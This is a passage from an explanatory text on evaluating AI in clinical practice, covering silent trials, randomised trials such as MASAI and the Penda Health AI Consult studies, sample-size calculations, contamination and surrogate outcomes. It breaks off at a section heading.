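Only the first silent trial is free of the model's influence, because staff start to act on the model once it is in use. A hospital can still run an updated version silently beside the one in use, but patients' outcomes will reflect the care that the old version prompted.

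### What silence cannot show

A silent trial can show how many alerts a system produces, but not how many of them a tired nurse would dismiss or whether acting on them helps the patient. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* therefore calls for a separate comparative study of the benefits of alerts and the unnecessary checks they cause.

Suppose a silent trial finds that a model would have given an early warning for 100 patients a year. If staff acted on half of the warnings and earlier treatment saved one in ten of those patients, using the model would save five lives a year. If they acted on a fifth and earlier treatment saved one in 50, it would save one life every two and a half years. The silent trial would have the same results in both cases, and even if the extra treatment did more harm than good.

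Accuracy can also change once people see the output. If an alert leads a doctor to order a blood test sooner, the result becomes an input for the next prediction, so the model uses data it would not have had at that point in the silent trial.

This limit is even stricter for driverless cars. Software running silently while a human drives can log that it would have braked. But other cars respond to what the driver did, so a few seconds later the software is in a situation that its own driving might never have produced.

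## Randomised trials of decisions made with AI

A silent trial doesn't show whether people fare better when someone acts on a model's output, but a randomised trial can. Decision-makers use the system in only one of the trial's two groups, called arms. The arms otherwise differ only by chance, even in risks that nobody recorded. If the trial is large enough, chance is unlikely to explain a difference in outcomes, and the likely cause is the AI-supported way of working.

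A randomised trial of decisions made with AI tests the users and the rules they follow as well as the model. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI for reading mammograms (breast X-rays), radiologists saw the AI's score, which also determined whether one or two of them read the scan. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, as described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read every scan without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the scan to a consensus meeting even if neither had flagged it. MASAI's arrangement saves reading time and ScreenTrustCAD's adds a reader, so evidence for one doesn't show that the other works, even with the same software.

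Decision-support tools show a similar pattern. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, reports that results differ clearly between AI built into clinicians' workflow and AI that only delivers passive alerts.

### What chance decides

Researchers can randomise patients, clinicians, sites or periods of time. Randomising individual patients requires the fewest participants, but the same clinician then handles cases in both arms. The Dane County bail trial had this weakness, since a judge who saw the risk score in some cases could apply what they learned to the others.

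Randomising clinicians avoids this, although colleagues may still talk to each other. Randomising whole hospitals separates the arms better, but a trial can rarely recruit many hospitals, and two hospitals may differ in ways that randomisation can't balance. In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts without the system, and the sites switch to it one after another in random order. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) mentions a stepped-wedge trial in four stroke centres. This design suits organisations that want every site to end up with the system. But more sites use the AI later in the trial than earlier, so the analysis has to separate the AI's effect from anything else that changed over time.

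A trial can also randomise what happens after the prediction. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustMRI, in which researchers used AI to score mammograms that radiologists had judged normal. They invited the women with the highest 6.9% of scores to take part and randomly assigned them to an extra MRI scan or none. This design tests whether acting on a high score helps, and it enrols only women whose care the score would change. It can't show how an extra MRI would affect women with lower scores.

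### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 2.0% of patients die under usual care and the researchers hope that AI will lower this to 1.5%. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, the number of people in each arm is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 0.842 again stands for 80% power, and 1.96 replaces the 1.645 used for driverless cars because the trial tests for differences in either direction. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.0344 / 0.000025, or about 10,800 people per arm. If AI only lowered the death rate to 1.75%, the trial would need about 46,200 per arm.

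Cluster randomisation takes more people than individual randomisation, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. The sample has to grow by a factor called the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of patients in each cluster and *ρ* is the intra-cluster correlation between their outcomes. This is the same factor that corrected for variants of one prompt in red-team tests.

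If each clinician treats 90 patients, even a *ρ* of 0.01 gives a design effect of 1.89. This nearly doubles the required sample size, to about 20,400 patients and 227 clinicians per arm.

Adding patients can't make up for having too few clusters. However many patients a cluster has, it provides no more information than 1/*ρ* independent patients, which is 100 here. The trial therefore needs at least 108 clusters per arm. A trial that randomised 20 hospitals with this correlation could not reliably detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, even with a million patients.

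### Keeping the arms apart

Contamination occurs when people in the control arm get some of the benefit of the AI. A doctor may consult a chatbot without permission, or learn from the AI's advice on one patient and apply it to the next. If a fifth of control patients benefit as if they had been in the AI arm, the control death rate falls to 1.9%, the difference between the arms shrinks to 0.4 percentage points, and the trial needs 16,400 people per arm. Clusters of 90 would require 20,400, and contamination would have to reach nearly 30% before clustering needed fewer people. Contamination also makes the AI look less effective than it is, which a larger sample doesn't correct.

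The measured effect also shrinks when clinicians in the AI arm don't use the tool. Researchers usually analyse everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to, whether or not the clinician opened the tool, which is called an intention-to-treat analysis. Leaving out the unopened cases would bias the comparison, because clinicians may use AI for their hardest patients or only when they have time. The table assumes that AI lowers the risk from 2.0% to 1.5% only for patients whose clinician uses it.

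| Situation | People needed per arm |
|---|---|
| Patients randomised singly, arms fully separate | 10,800 |
| 20% of control patients get the benefit | 16,400 |
| Clusters of 90 patients | 20,400 |
| Clinicians use the tool for 68% of patients | 24,400 |
| Clusters of 900 patients | 107,800 |
| Clinicians use the tool for 30% of patients | 131,700 |

Contamination and non-use can hide a benefit in a trial designed to find one. They are more dangerous in a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new method is worse than the old one by more than a fixed margin, because anything that makes the arms more alike helps a worse method pass.

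Blinding keeps people from knowing which arm a case is in, so that their expectations don't influence the result. Clinicians who use an AI system's output know that they have it, so they can't be blinded, but researchers can still blind the patients and whoever records the outcomes. They can also choose an outcome that leaves little room for opinion, such as death.

As in a silent trial, the model has to stay the same throughout, or the result will be an average over two versions rather than a measurement of either. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the model version, monitoring whether participants follow the instructions about AI use, and choosing the unit of randomisation according to how participants could influence one another. For closed models that run on a supplier's servers, researchers also need to keep the prompts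 and logs, because that version may later become unavailable.

### MASAI: one radiologist or two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. But it takes a lot of work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Swedish researchers wanted to know whether AI could pick out the scans that need a second reader.

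Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four breast-screening sites in southwest Sweden to have their scans read with or without AI. In the control arm, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other arm, a commercial system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists displayed these marks only after reading the scan without them. The radiologists, who always made the final decision, had instructions to recall women with roughly the highest 1% of scores for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

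The researchers planned a safety check after about 80,000 women. They could have stopped the trial if detection in the AI arm had dropped to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, but it was 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the control arm. The scores of the 39,996 women in the AI arm at that point show why one reader was often enough:

| AI score | Radiologists | Scans | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
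| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

(The software gave no score for the other 306.) More than six women with low scores may have had cancer, because the radiologists knew the scores and may have looked less hard at scans that the AI had rated low-risk. Lång and colleagues designed the trial to take advantage of this bias. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and to miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. A cancer that both the software and the radiologist missed would be found only later, so the trial had to follow the women for at least two years.

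Less than 1% of women received the wrong kind of reading in the trial reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). A software failure left 342 scans in the AI arm without an AI analysis. Another 26 women in that arm had standard reading after a repeat scan, and 30 women in the control arm had AI reading for the same reason. The researchers kept all these women in their original arms. The errors were too few to have hidden much of any difference between the arms.

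In MASAI, a computer assigned each scan to an arm after the radiographer had taken it, so neither the woman nor the radiographer knew which arm it was in. The radiologists did know, and the same 16 read for both arms, each rolling a die before a session to decide which arm to read for. They may have learned from the AI's marks what an early cancer looks like and then found more cancers in the control arm too, in which case the trial understates the benefit of AI.

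The final results combine figures from Hernström and colleagues and from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026). The interval cancer counts come from AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026).

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
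| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, the radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers per woman screened (interval 9% to 51%). The number of false alarms barely differed, at 772 and 765.

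The gain in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers, which gives 338/420 in the AI arm and 262/355 in the control arm. Most of the gain comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. If the AI arm had had as many interval cancers as the control arm (93), its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Some small cancers would never have caused harm, and finding more of them raises sensitivity without helping anyone. Hernström and colleagues report that the extra cancers were mainly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. Detection of the least aggressive kind of non-invasive cancer did not increase, which makes it less likely that harmless cancers account for most of the gain.

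### The reported 12% reduction

Before the trial, the researchers chose the rate of interval cancers as its main outcome. Interval cancers are those that screening does not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of the last scheduled one. They generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. Because AI would save so much reading, the researchers were prepared to accept up to 20% more interval cancers than with double reading, or about 0.35 extra cases per 1,000 women at the control arm's rate. This margin is a value judgement, because statistics can't determine whether the saved work justifies the extra cancers.

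The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, which is where the reported 12% reduction comes from. The 95% interval for a ratio of two small rates depends almost entirely on the numbers of cases, *a* and *b*:

interval = ratio × *e*^(±1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*))

The confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates, based on 82 cases with AI and 93 without, runs from 0.65 to 1.18. It lies entirely below the non-inferiority margin of 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed the non-inferiority test. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish a reduction. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten (*p* = 0.41). In absolute terms, The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives 0.21 fewer cases per 1,000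 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

MASAI's 12% reduction in interval cancers was not statistically significant, as an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, notes. Showing a true reduction of this size with 80% power would take nearly 600,000 women per arm, about 11 times as many as MASAI had. Some commentators still took the reduction as proven. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, writes of "significant decreases" in interval cancers. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), calls the 12% a clinically relevant improvement.

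Gommers and colleagues also report fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes, 43 against 59, but they report no statistical test of the difference. By the same formula, the confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.49 to 1.08, so this difference could also be due to chance.

MASAI passed narrowly and with some luck. If both arms had had 93 interval cancers, the confidence interval would have been about 0.75 to 1.33, and the trial would have been inconclusive. If AI-supported reading were exactly as good as double reading, a trial with these rates would have only about a one-in-four chance of passing. Lång and colleagues had expected at least 80% power, but with the rates that occurred, the trial would have had that much only if AI truly cut interval cancers by more than a fifth. Low power makes a good method likely to fail, but it does not undermine the verdict, because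 a method that really caused 20% more interval cancers would still have had only about a 2.5% chance of passing.

### Trials in which AI did not improve diagnosis

Spotting growths in the bowel is a narrow task, like reading scans. In a randomised trial of 685 patients cited by Sánchez, AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Trials of open-ended diagnosis have been less encouraging.

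In the ALLIANCE trial, Kremer, Knitza and colleagues randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three written cases of rheumatic disease with or without Prof. Valmed, a language model certified for medical use in the European Union. The diagnosis that physicians considered most likely was correct in 33.3% of cases with the model and 35.0% without it (MedPage Today, *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?*, 2026). Physicians with the model took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for those without it.

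Physicians in both arms of the trial first gave a diagnosis without help. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), accuracy then rose from 22.2% to 33.3% in the AI arm and from 23.3% to 35.0% in the control arm. Accuracy rose in the control arm because those physicians looked things up too. A study without a control arm could have presented the 11-point gain in the AI arm as the effect of AI. Under the trial's registry entry, reproduced on the website Syfrah, control physicians could use any resource except large language models. The trial therefore compares the model with ordinary reference tools, and the comparison depends on the control physicians having followed that rule.

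ALLIANCE was too small to rule out a benefit from the model. With about 120 diagnoses per arm, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about 12 points, even before accounting for each physician having contributed three diagnoses. The model might improve accuracy by as much as 10 points or reduce it by as much as 14. Physicians listed the right diagnosis among their top three more often with the model (49.2% against 39.2%), but this difference could also be due to chance.

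The result was poor partly because the model on its own was right only 33.3% of the time, no better than a physician with a search engine. In an earlier trial, by contrast, the model did well but physicians gained little from it. Sánchez reports that GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic reasoning, while physicians with access to it scored 76% and those without it 74%. GPT-4 is several generations old, but a more accurate model would not by itself have fixed this, because the physicians already had access to much better answers than they gave.

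### Too much reliance and too little use

In ALLIANCE, the physicians' average confidence rose from 39% to 57% with the model's help, while they were right only a third of the time. Kremer, Knitza and colleagues found signs of substantial over-reliance, meaning that physicians accepted wrong advice, and few signs that they rejected correct advice. These analyses were exploratory. Confidence also exceeded accuracy in the control arm, so the model did not create the overconfidence.

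Training may not be enough to prevent over-reliance on AI. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's errors misled physicians even though they had been taught about AI.

A trial's average result can hide the harm done by wrong advice. Suppose doctors are right 75% of the time without AI, 85% of the time when the AI gives correct advice and 30% when it gives wrong advice. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, doctors who use it are right 79.5% of the time, and a trial would show a benefit. At a hospital where the AI is wrong in 30% of cases, the same doctors would be right only 68.5% of the time, which is worse than without it. Researchers should therefore report results separately for cases in which the AI was right and wrong. If the AI's natural errors are too rare for that, researchers can insert wrong advice into written cases, which they could not do with real patients.

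Doctors can also stop using a system that gives good advice. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* of SHAKED, a decision aid built on several language models. The four-week study included 1,138 patients across two parallel emergency units, one with access to SHAKED and one working as usual. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. Doctors' use fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

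Each extra hour on shift lowered the odds that a doctor would open the software by 28%. At that rate, a doctor with a 50% chance of using it at the start of a shift would have about a 7% chance eight hours later. Yesil attributes the overall decline to tiredness, but tiredness within a shift can't easily explain a fall over four weeks, because it doesn't carry over to the next shift. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which patients the software was useful for. The odds that they would use it were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

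The study provides little evidence about how SHAKED would affect patients if doctors used it more. It also had only one unit in each arm, so even if the units had been assigned at random, nobody could separate the software's effect from other differences between them. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* lists distrust, disrupted workflow and alert fatigue as common reasons why clinicians in acute care don't adopt such systems. A trial that records use hour by hour, as this one did, can at least show when clinicians stop using the system.

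### What randomisation does not settle

Randomisation makes the comparison fair for the people in the trial, but it doesn't make them typical. Radiologists at one unit in Malmö did all of MASAI's readings, on scans from one make of machine. Most of the radiologists had more than five years' experience, and the researchers did not record race or ethnicity. A programme with less experienced radiologists might get worse results from single reading, or gain more from the AI's marks.

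Even the amount of reading saved could differ elsewhere. In the first part of MASAI, 7.2% of scans scored 10 and so went to two radiologists. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran the same version of Transpara on 117,709 past scans from Norway, taken on another make of machine, and 10.1% scored 10.

A trial also tests only one version of the software. MASAI used version 1.7, and version 2.1 was available to clinics from December 2024, more than a year before Gommers and colleagues published the main result. On the Norwegian scans, version 2.1 gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers with a score of 10 stayed at about 45%, although 23 of the 200 moved up to that score and 24 moved down from it. The new version looks better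 overall, but some women with cancer would have their scans read by one reader instead of two if clinics switched to it.

Lång and colleagues plan to store MASAI's scans so that researchers can run new versions of the AI on them. This would show how the scores change, but not how radiologists would respond to the new scores. Regulators as well as researchers need to consider how much new evidence an update should require.

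Most trials are too small to detect rare harms. A harm that affects one woman in 100,000 has a 59% chance of not occurring among the 53,043 women in MASAI's AI arm. If it occurred once, nobody could tell from the numbers whether AI had caused it.

Trials can also miss slow changes. MASAI covered a single round of screening. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may rely on AI more once studies have shown it to be safe, so the trial could change the behaviour it measured. Skills may also fade. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors' adenoma detection without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. That study compared periods before and after, without randomisation, so something else may have caused the fall.

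### Reporting standards

Readers can judge these limits only if researchers describe what they tested. CONSORT is a widely used checklist for reporting randomised trials, and its 2020 extension, CONSORT-AI, adds 14 items for medical AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* summarises these items as covering the version of the algorithm, the origin of its training data, the policy on updates and how people interacted with the system. Under a companion standard, SPIRIT-AI, the protocol that researchers write before a trial starts should specify the system's intended use, its inputs, what users will see and how researchers will handle updates.

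The 2026 principles extend this to trials outside medicine and to general-purpose models that change quickly. The 33 guidelines come under five headings: whether the outcome measures what it should, whether AI caused the difference, where else the result applies, whether the statistics support it, and whether others can check the work. For new causal claims, they set the threshold at a *p*-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. By that standard, MASAI's increase in cancers found at screening (*p* = 0.0021) would count as established, but its gain in sensitivity (*p* = 0.031) would not. In the example of deaths falling from 2.0% to 1.5%, the stricter threshold raises the number of people needed per arm from 10,800 to about 18,300.

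## Choosing the outcome a trial measures

A well-run trial can still leave its main question unanswered if it measures the wrong outcome. Researchers choose a primary outcome in advance, calculate the sample size from it and base their main conclusion on it. MASAI could have finished much sooner with cancers found at screening as its primary outcome instead of interval cancers, but it would not have shown whether single reading left more cancers undetected.

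### From accuracy to lasting harm

The outcomes a medical trial can measure range from the accuracy of the model's output to the health of the patient. Accuracy, such as the share of alerts that experts consider correct, is closest to the model. Next come the quality of the decisions people make with the model's help, then short-term events such as a return visit with the same symptoms, and finally death or lasting disability. For driverless cars, the outcomes range from disengagements through minor crashes to deaths.

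Outcomes that matter more are usually rarer, take longer to appear and depend more on things the AI can't influence. Suppose that 2% of patients have a bad outcome, and that an AI system prevents half of the bad outcomes caused by clinical errors. If errors cause all of the bad outcomes, the rate falls to 1%, and a trial needs about 2,300 people per arm for 80% power. If errors cause only a fifth of them, the rate falls to 1.8%, and the trial needs about 73,000 people per arm.

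Most researchers have therefore measured something easier. Topol's *When medical AI is lifesaving* reviewed 88 randomised trials of medical AI and found that most measured intermediate outcomes, such as whether a polyp was detected, and none had death as the primary outcome. The trial of AI alerts for ECGs, at two hospitals in Taiwan, was the first that did. Among nearly 16,000 patients, the alerts reduced deaths from any cause within 90 days by 17%. Death was a practical outcome to measure there because hospital patients die much more often than people visiting a local clinic.

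### What a surrogate has to satisfy

A surrogate outcome is measured in place of the outcome that matters, much as a proxy label replaces the true label in training data. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) sets out what researchers should report when they use one. Surrogates make trials shorter, smaller and cheaper, but short, small trials also provide less evidence about harms.

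A surrogate can replace the real outcome in a trial only if treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the real outcome, by an amount that researchers can predict. It isn't enough that patients with a better surrogate result tend to do better. Blood pressure meets this standard for drugs. Across 123 trials with 613,815 participants, larger reductions in blood pressure went with larger reductions in strokes, heart failure and deaths. But a surrogate that works for one treatment may not work for another. Manyara and colleagues want more evidence before researchers rely on blood pressure in trials of renal denervation, a procedure that disables nerves leading to the kidneys.

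In 1989 Prentice proposed a stricter test, which *Informed decision‐making* describes. In simplified form, its key condition is

P(outcome | surrogate, trial arm) = P(outcome | surrogate)

In words, once we know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which arm the patient was in tells us nothing more about the outcome.

Clinical errors can easily fail this test. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 visits involve an error. The error is serious in 100 visits, and 10% of those patients get worse. It is trivial in the other 400, and 1% of those patients get worse, the same as after a visit without errors. In total, 10 + 4 + 5 = 19 patients get worse. If an AI system eliminates 100 of the trivial errors, the error rate falls by a fifth, but 19 patients still get worse. Among patients whose visit involved an error, 3.25% get worse with the system and 2.8% without it, because the remaining errors are more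 serious on average. The equation fails because the outcome still depends on the arm.

Manyara and colleagues consider Prentice's criteria important in theory but of limited use in practice. A more practical measure is the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that predicts a benefit in the real outcome. To estimate it, researchers need earlier trials that measured both outcomes. They sometimes have to borrow the threshold. In one heart-failure trial, researchers aimed for a 40-metre gain in how far patients could walk in six minutes, a figure based on trials in a different disease.

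Trials of AI for colonoscopy usually measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with high rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later. However, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, nobody can infer from this how many cancers AI prevents, because many of the extra adenomas it finds are tiny. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial, doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, with AI as without. AI also leads doctors to remove 11% to 39% more polyps that could not have become cancer, and each removal carries some risk. No randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

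### AI Consult and the quality of notes

Two studies of the same tool in Kenya measured outcomes at almost every level. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the medical record as the officer fills it in. A green signal means no concerns, yellow offers optional advice, and red warns of a serious problem. Officers must acknowledge a red alert before they continue, but they can reject its advice.

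*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given half of the officers in each clinic access to AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had access, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (in about 29% of visits, compared with about 34.5% without it) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about 49%, compared with about 57%).

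The physicians based their judgments on the notes, though, rather than on the patients themselves. AI Consult encouraged officers to write more, and by the end of the study their notes were typically 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the "errors" it prevented may therefore have been gaps in the notes rather than in the care. Two physicians rating the same visit also agreed only moderately more often than they would by chance. The longer notes are the bigger worry, because random disagreement tends to hide a real difference rather than create a false one. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

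The improvement also depended on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Visits ended with an unresolved red alert nearly as often for officers with AI Consult as for the comparison group, where the software ran without showing its alerts. Penda then coached officers and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert dropped to 20% for officers with AI Consult and stayed at 40% in the comparison group.

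When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, and only about 38% of patients answered.

Korom and colleagues also found that patients given inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%). These patients may have been satisfied because they got the drugs they wanted. If a trial counted visits to other clinics as failures, a tool could therefore score worse for preventing unnecessary prescriptions.

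### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether AI Consult helped patients. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and family physicians who did not know which arm the patient was in judged each reported event.

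The researchers expressed most results as odds ratios. An odds ratio is the odds of an event in the AI arm divided by the odds in the control arm, so 1 means no difference. These figures allow for differences between clinics and between officers:

| Outcome | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) | Better with AI |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) | Better with AI |
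| Correct use of antibiotics for fever | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) | No clear difference |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) | No clear difference |
| Hospitalisation or death | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) | No clear difference |

The notes and treatment plans were better, but the researchers mostly found no improvement in the specific kinds of care they checked: antibiotics, malaria drugs, high blood pressure and child malnutrition. Some of these groups were small (only 315 patients in the antibiotic comparison), so the researchers could have missed a benefit. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that better notes always meant better treatment.

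### Why the adjusted result favours AI

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI arm (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control arm (2.0%). The unadjusted odds ratio of 1.08 suggests AI did slightly worse, but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 favours AI.

This can happen if the AI arm had more of its patients at clinics where treatment often fails. Take two invented clinics, in each of which AI cuts failures by a quarter:

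| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic where failures are common | 16 of 400 (4.0%) | 36 of 1,200 (3.0%) |
| Clinic where failures are rare | 16 of 1,200 (1.3%) | 4 of 400 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 32 of 1,600 (2.0%) | 40 of 1,600 (2.5%) |

AI lowers the failure rate at both clinics, but the combined rate is higher with AI because three-quarters of the AI patients went to the clinic with more failures. Comparing patients within each clinic gives the right answer.

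The patients in the trial were spread about as unevenly. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI arm and 401 to the control arm, while Pipeline contributed 90 and 585. In the 2025 study, Penda had divided the officers within each clinic, but for the trial, the researchers randomised officers in blocks of four to eight, apparently without balancing the arms at each clinic.

The adjustment is reasonable, but Agweyu and colleagues do not give failure rates for each clinic, so readers can't check how much of the change it explains. Differences between individual officers may also have contributed. The estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 separate confirmations, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

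### How officers responded to red alerts

The panel of physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

The panel considered the officer's response justified in only 284 cases. Since officers rejected 232 alerts outright, at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from officers who had followed some or all of the advice. Many had probably acted on part of a sound alert and ignored the rest, which a better model alone would not fix. The review also covered only red alerts, so it can't show how often AI Consult gave a green signal when something was wrong.

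### No benefit, a small one, or the wrong outcome

One could conclude that AI Consult doesn't help patients, and the raw failure rates and the results for specific treatments are consistent with this. The trial at least makes a large benefit unlikely. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, and the interval for the odds ratio goes no lower than 0.55.

The trial can't exclude a smaller benefit. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. Running the model cost about 4 cents per patient, so if the estimate is right, each prevented failure cost about $8, not counting software, training and coaching. The estimate is imprecise mainly because the trial was planned around such a large effect. Agweyu and colleagues partly blame a lower failure rate than they expected, but the rate in the control arm was the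 2% they had planned for.

The next table gives the sample sizes needed to detect an odds ratio of 0.77 for different outcomes, before adjusting for clustering. The first rate comes from the 2025 study and the others from the trial.

| Outcome | Rate without AI | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic error, as rated by physicians | 34.5% | 1,100 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.0% | 13,200 |
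| Hospitalisation or death | 0.37% | 72,000 |
| Death | about 0.06% | more than 400,000 |

Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospitalisation and death would require more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), co-author Bilal Mateen puts the number at about 139,000. The article connects this figure with treatment failure, but the figure fits hospitalisation and death much better. About 40,000 patients would be enough for treatment failure, even with the trial's allowance for clustering. The article also reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is the adjusted fall in the odds. Readers could easily miss that more patients in the AI arm had a treatment failure.

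The third possibility is that AI Consult helps in ways that treatment failure within 14 days doesn't capture. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston points out that many conditions in primary care get better on their own. In those cases, good and bad decisions often have the same result. Michigan Public describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. An alert about his heart rate led the officer to listen to his heart, and a specialist confirmed a congenital defect. If she had sent him home without listening to his heart, his cold might well have cleared up within two weeks and the visit would have counted as a success.

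The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral. This made serious outcomes rarer and means the result can't show whether AI Consult helps or harms patients in an emergency.

A small, unproven benefit seems the most likely of these explanations. The boy's case shows that the outcome could miss a benefit, but not how often. A larger trial of the same outcome would settle only the short-term question.

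Researchers could also concentrate on the patients whose care the tool is likely to change. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* recommends that they state in advance how they expect the AI to help, and directly measure whether it helps in that way. AI Consult is meant to help by alerting officers to mistakes, which they then correct. Because the software can run silently in the control arm, researchers could compare only the patients in each arm whose visits triggered a red alert. Suppose these are 40% of patients, treatment fails for 4% of them, and AI cuts this to 2.8%. The trial would have to follow about 3,600 of these patients per arm. If it followed everyone, including patients whom the alerts could not help, it would need about 11,800 per arm.

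This comparison would have to use the first alert of each visit, because seeing an alert changes what officers write next. Even first alerts may become less comparable over time if officers in the AI arm learn to avoid triggering them.

### How long to follow people

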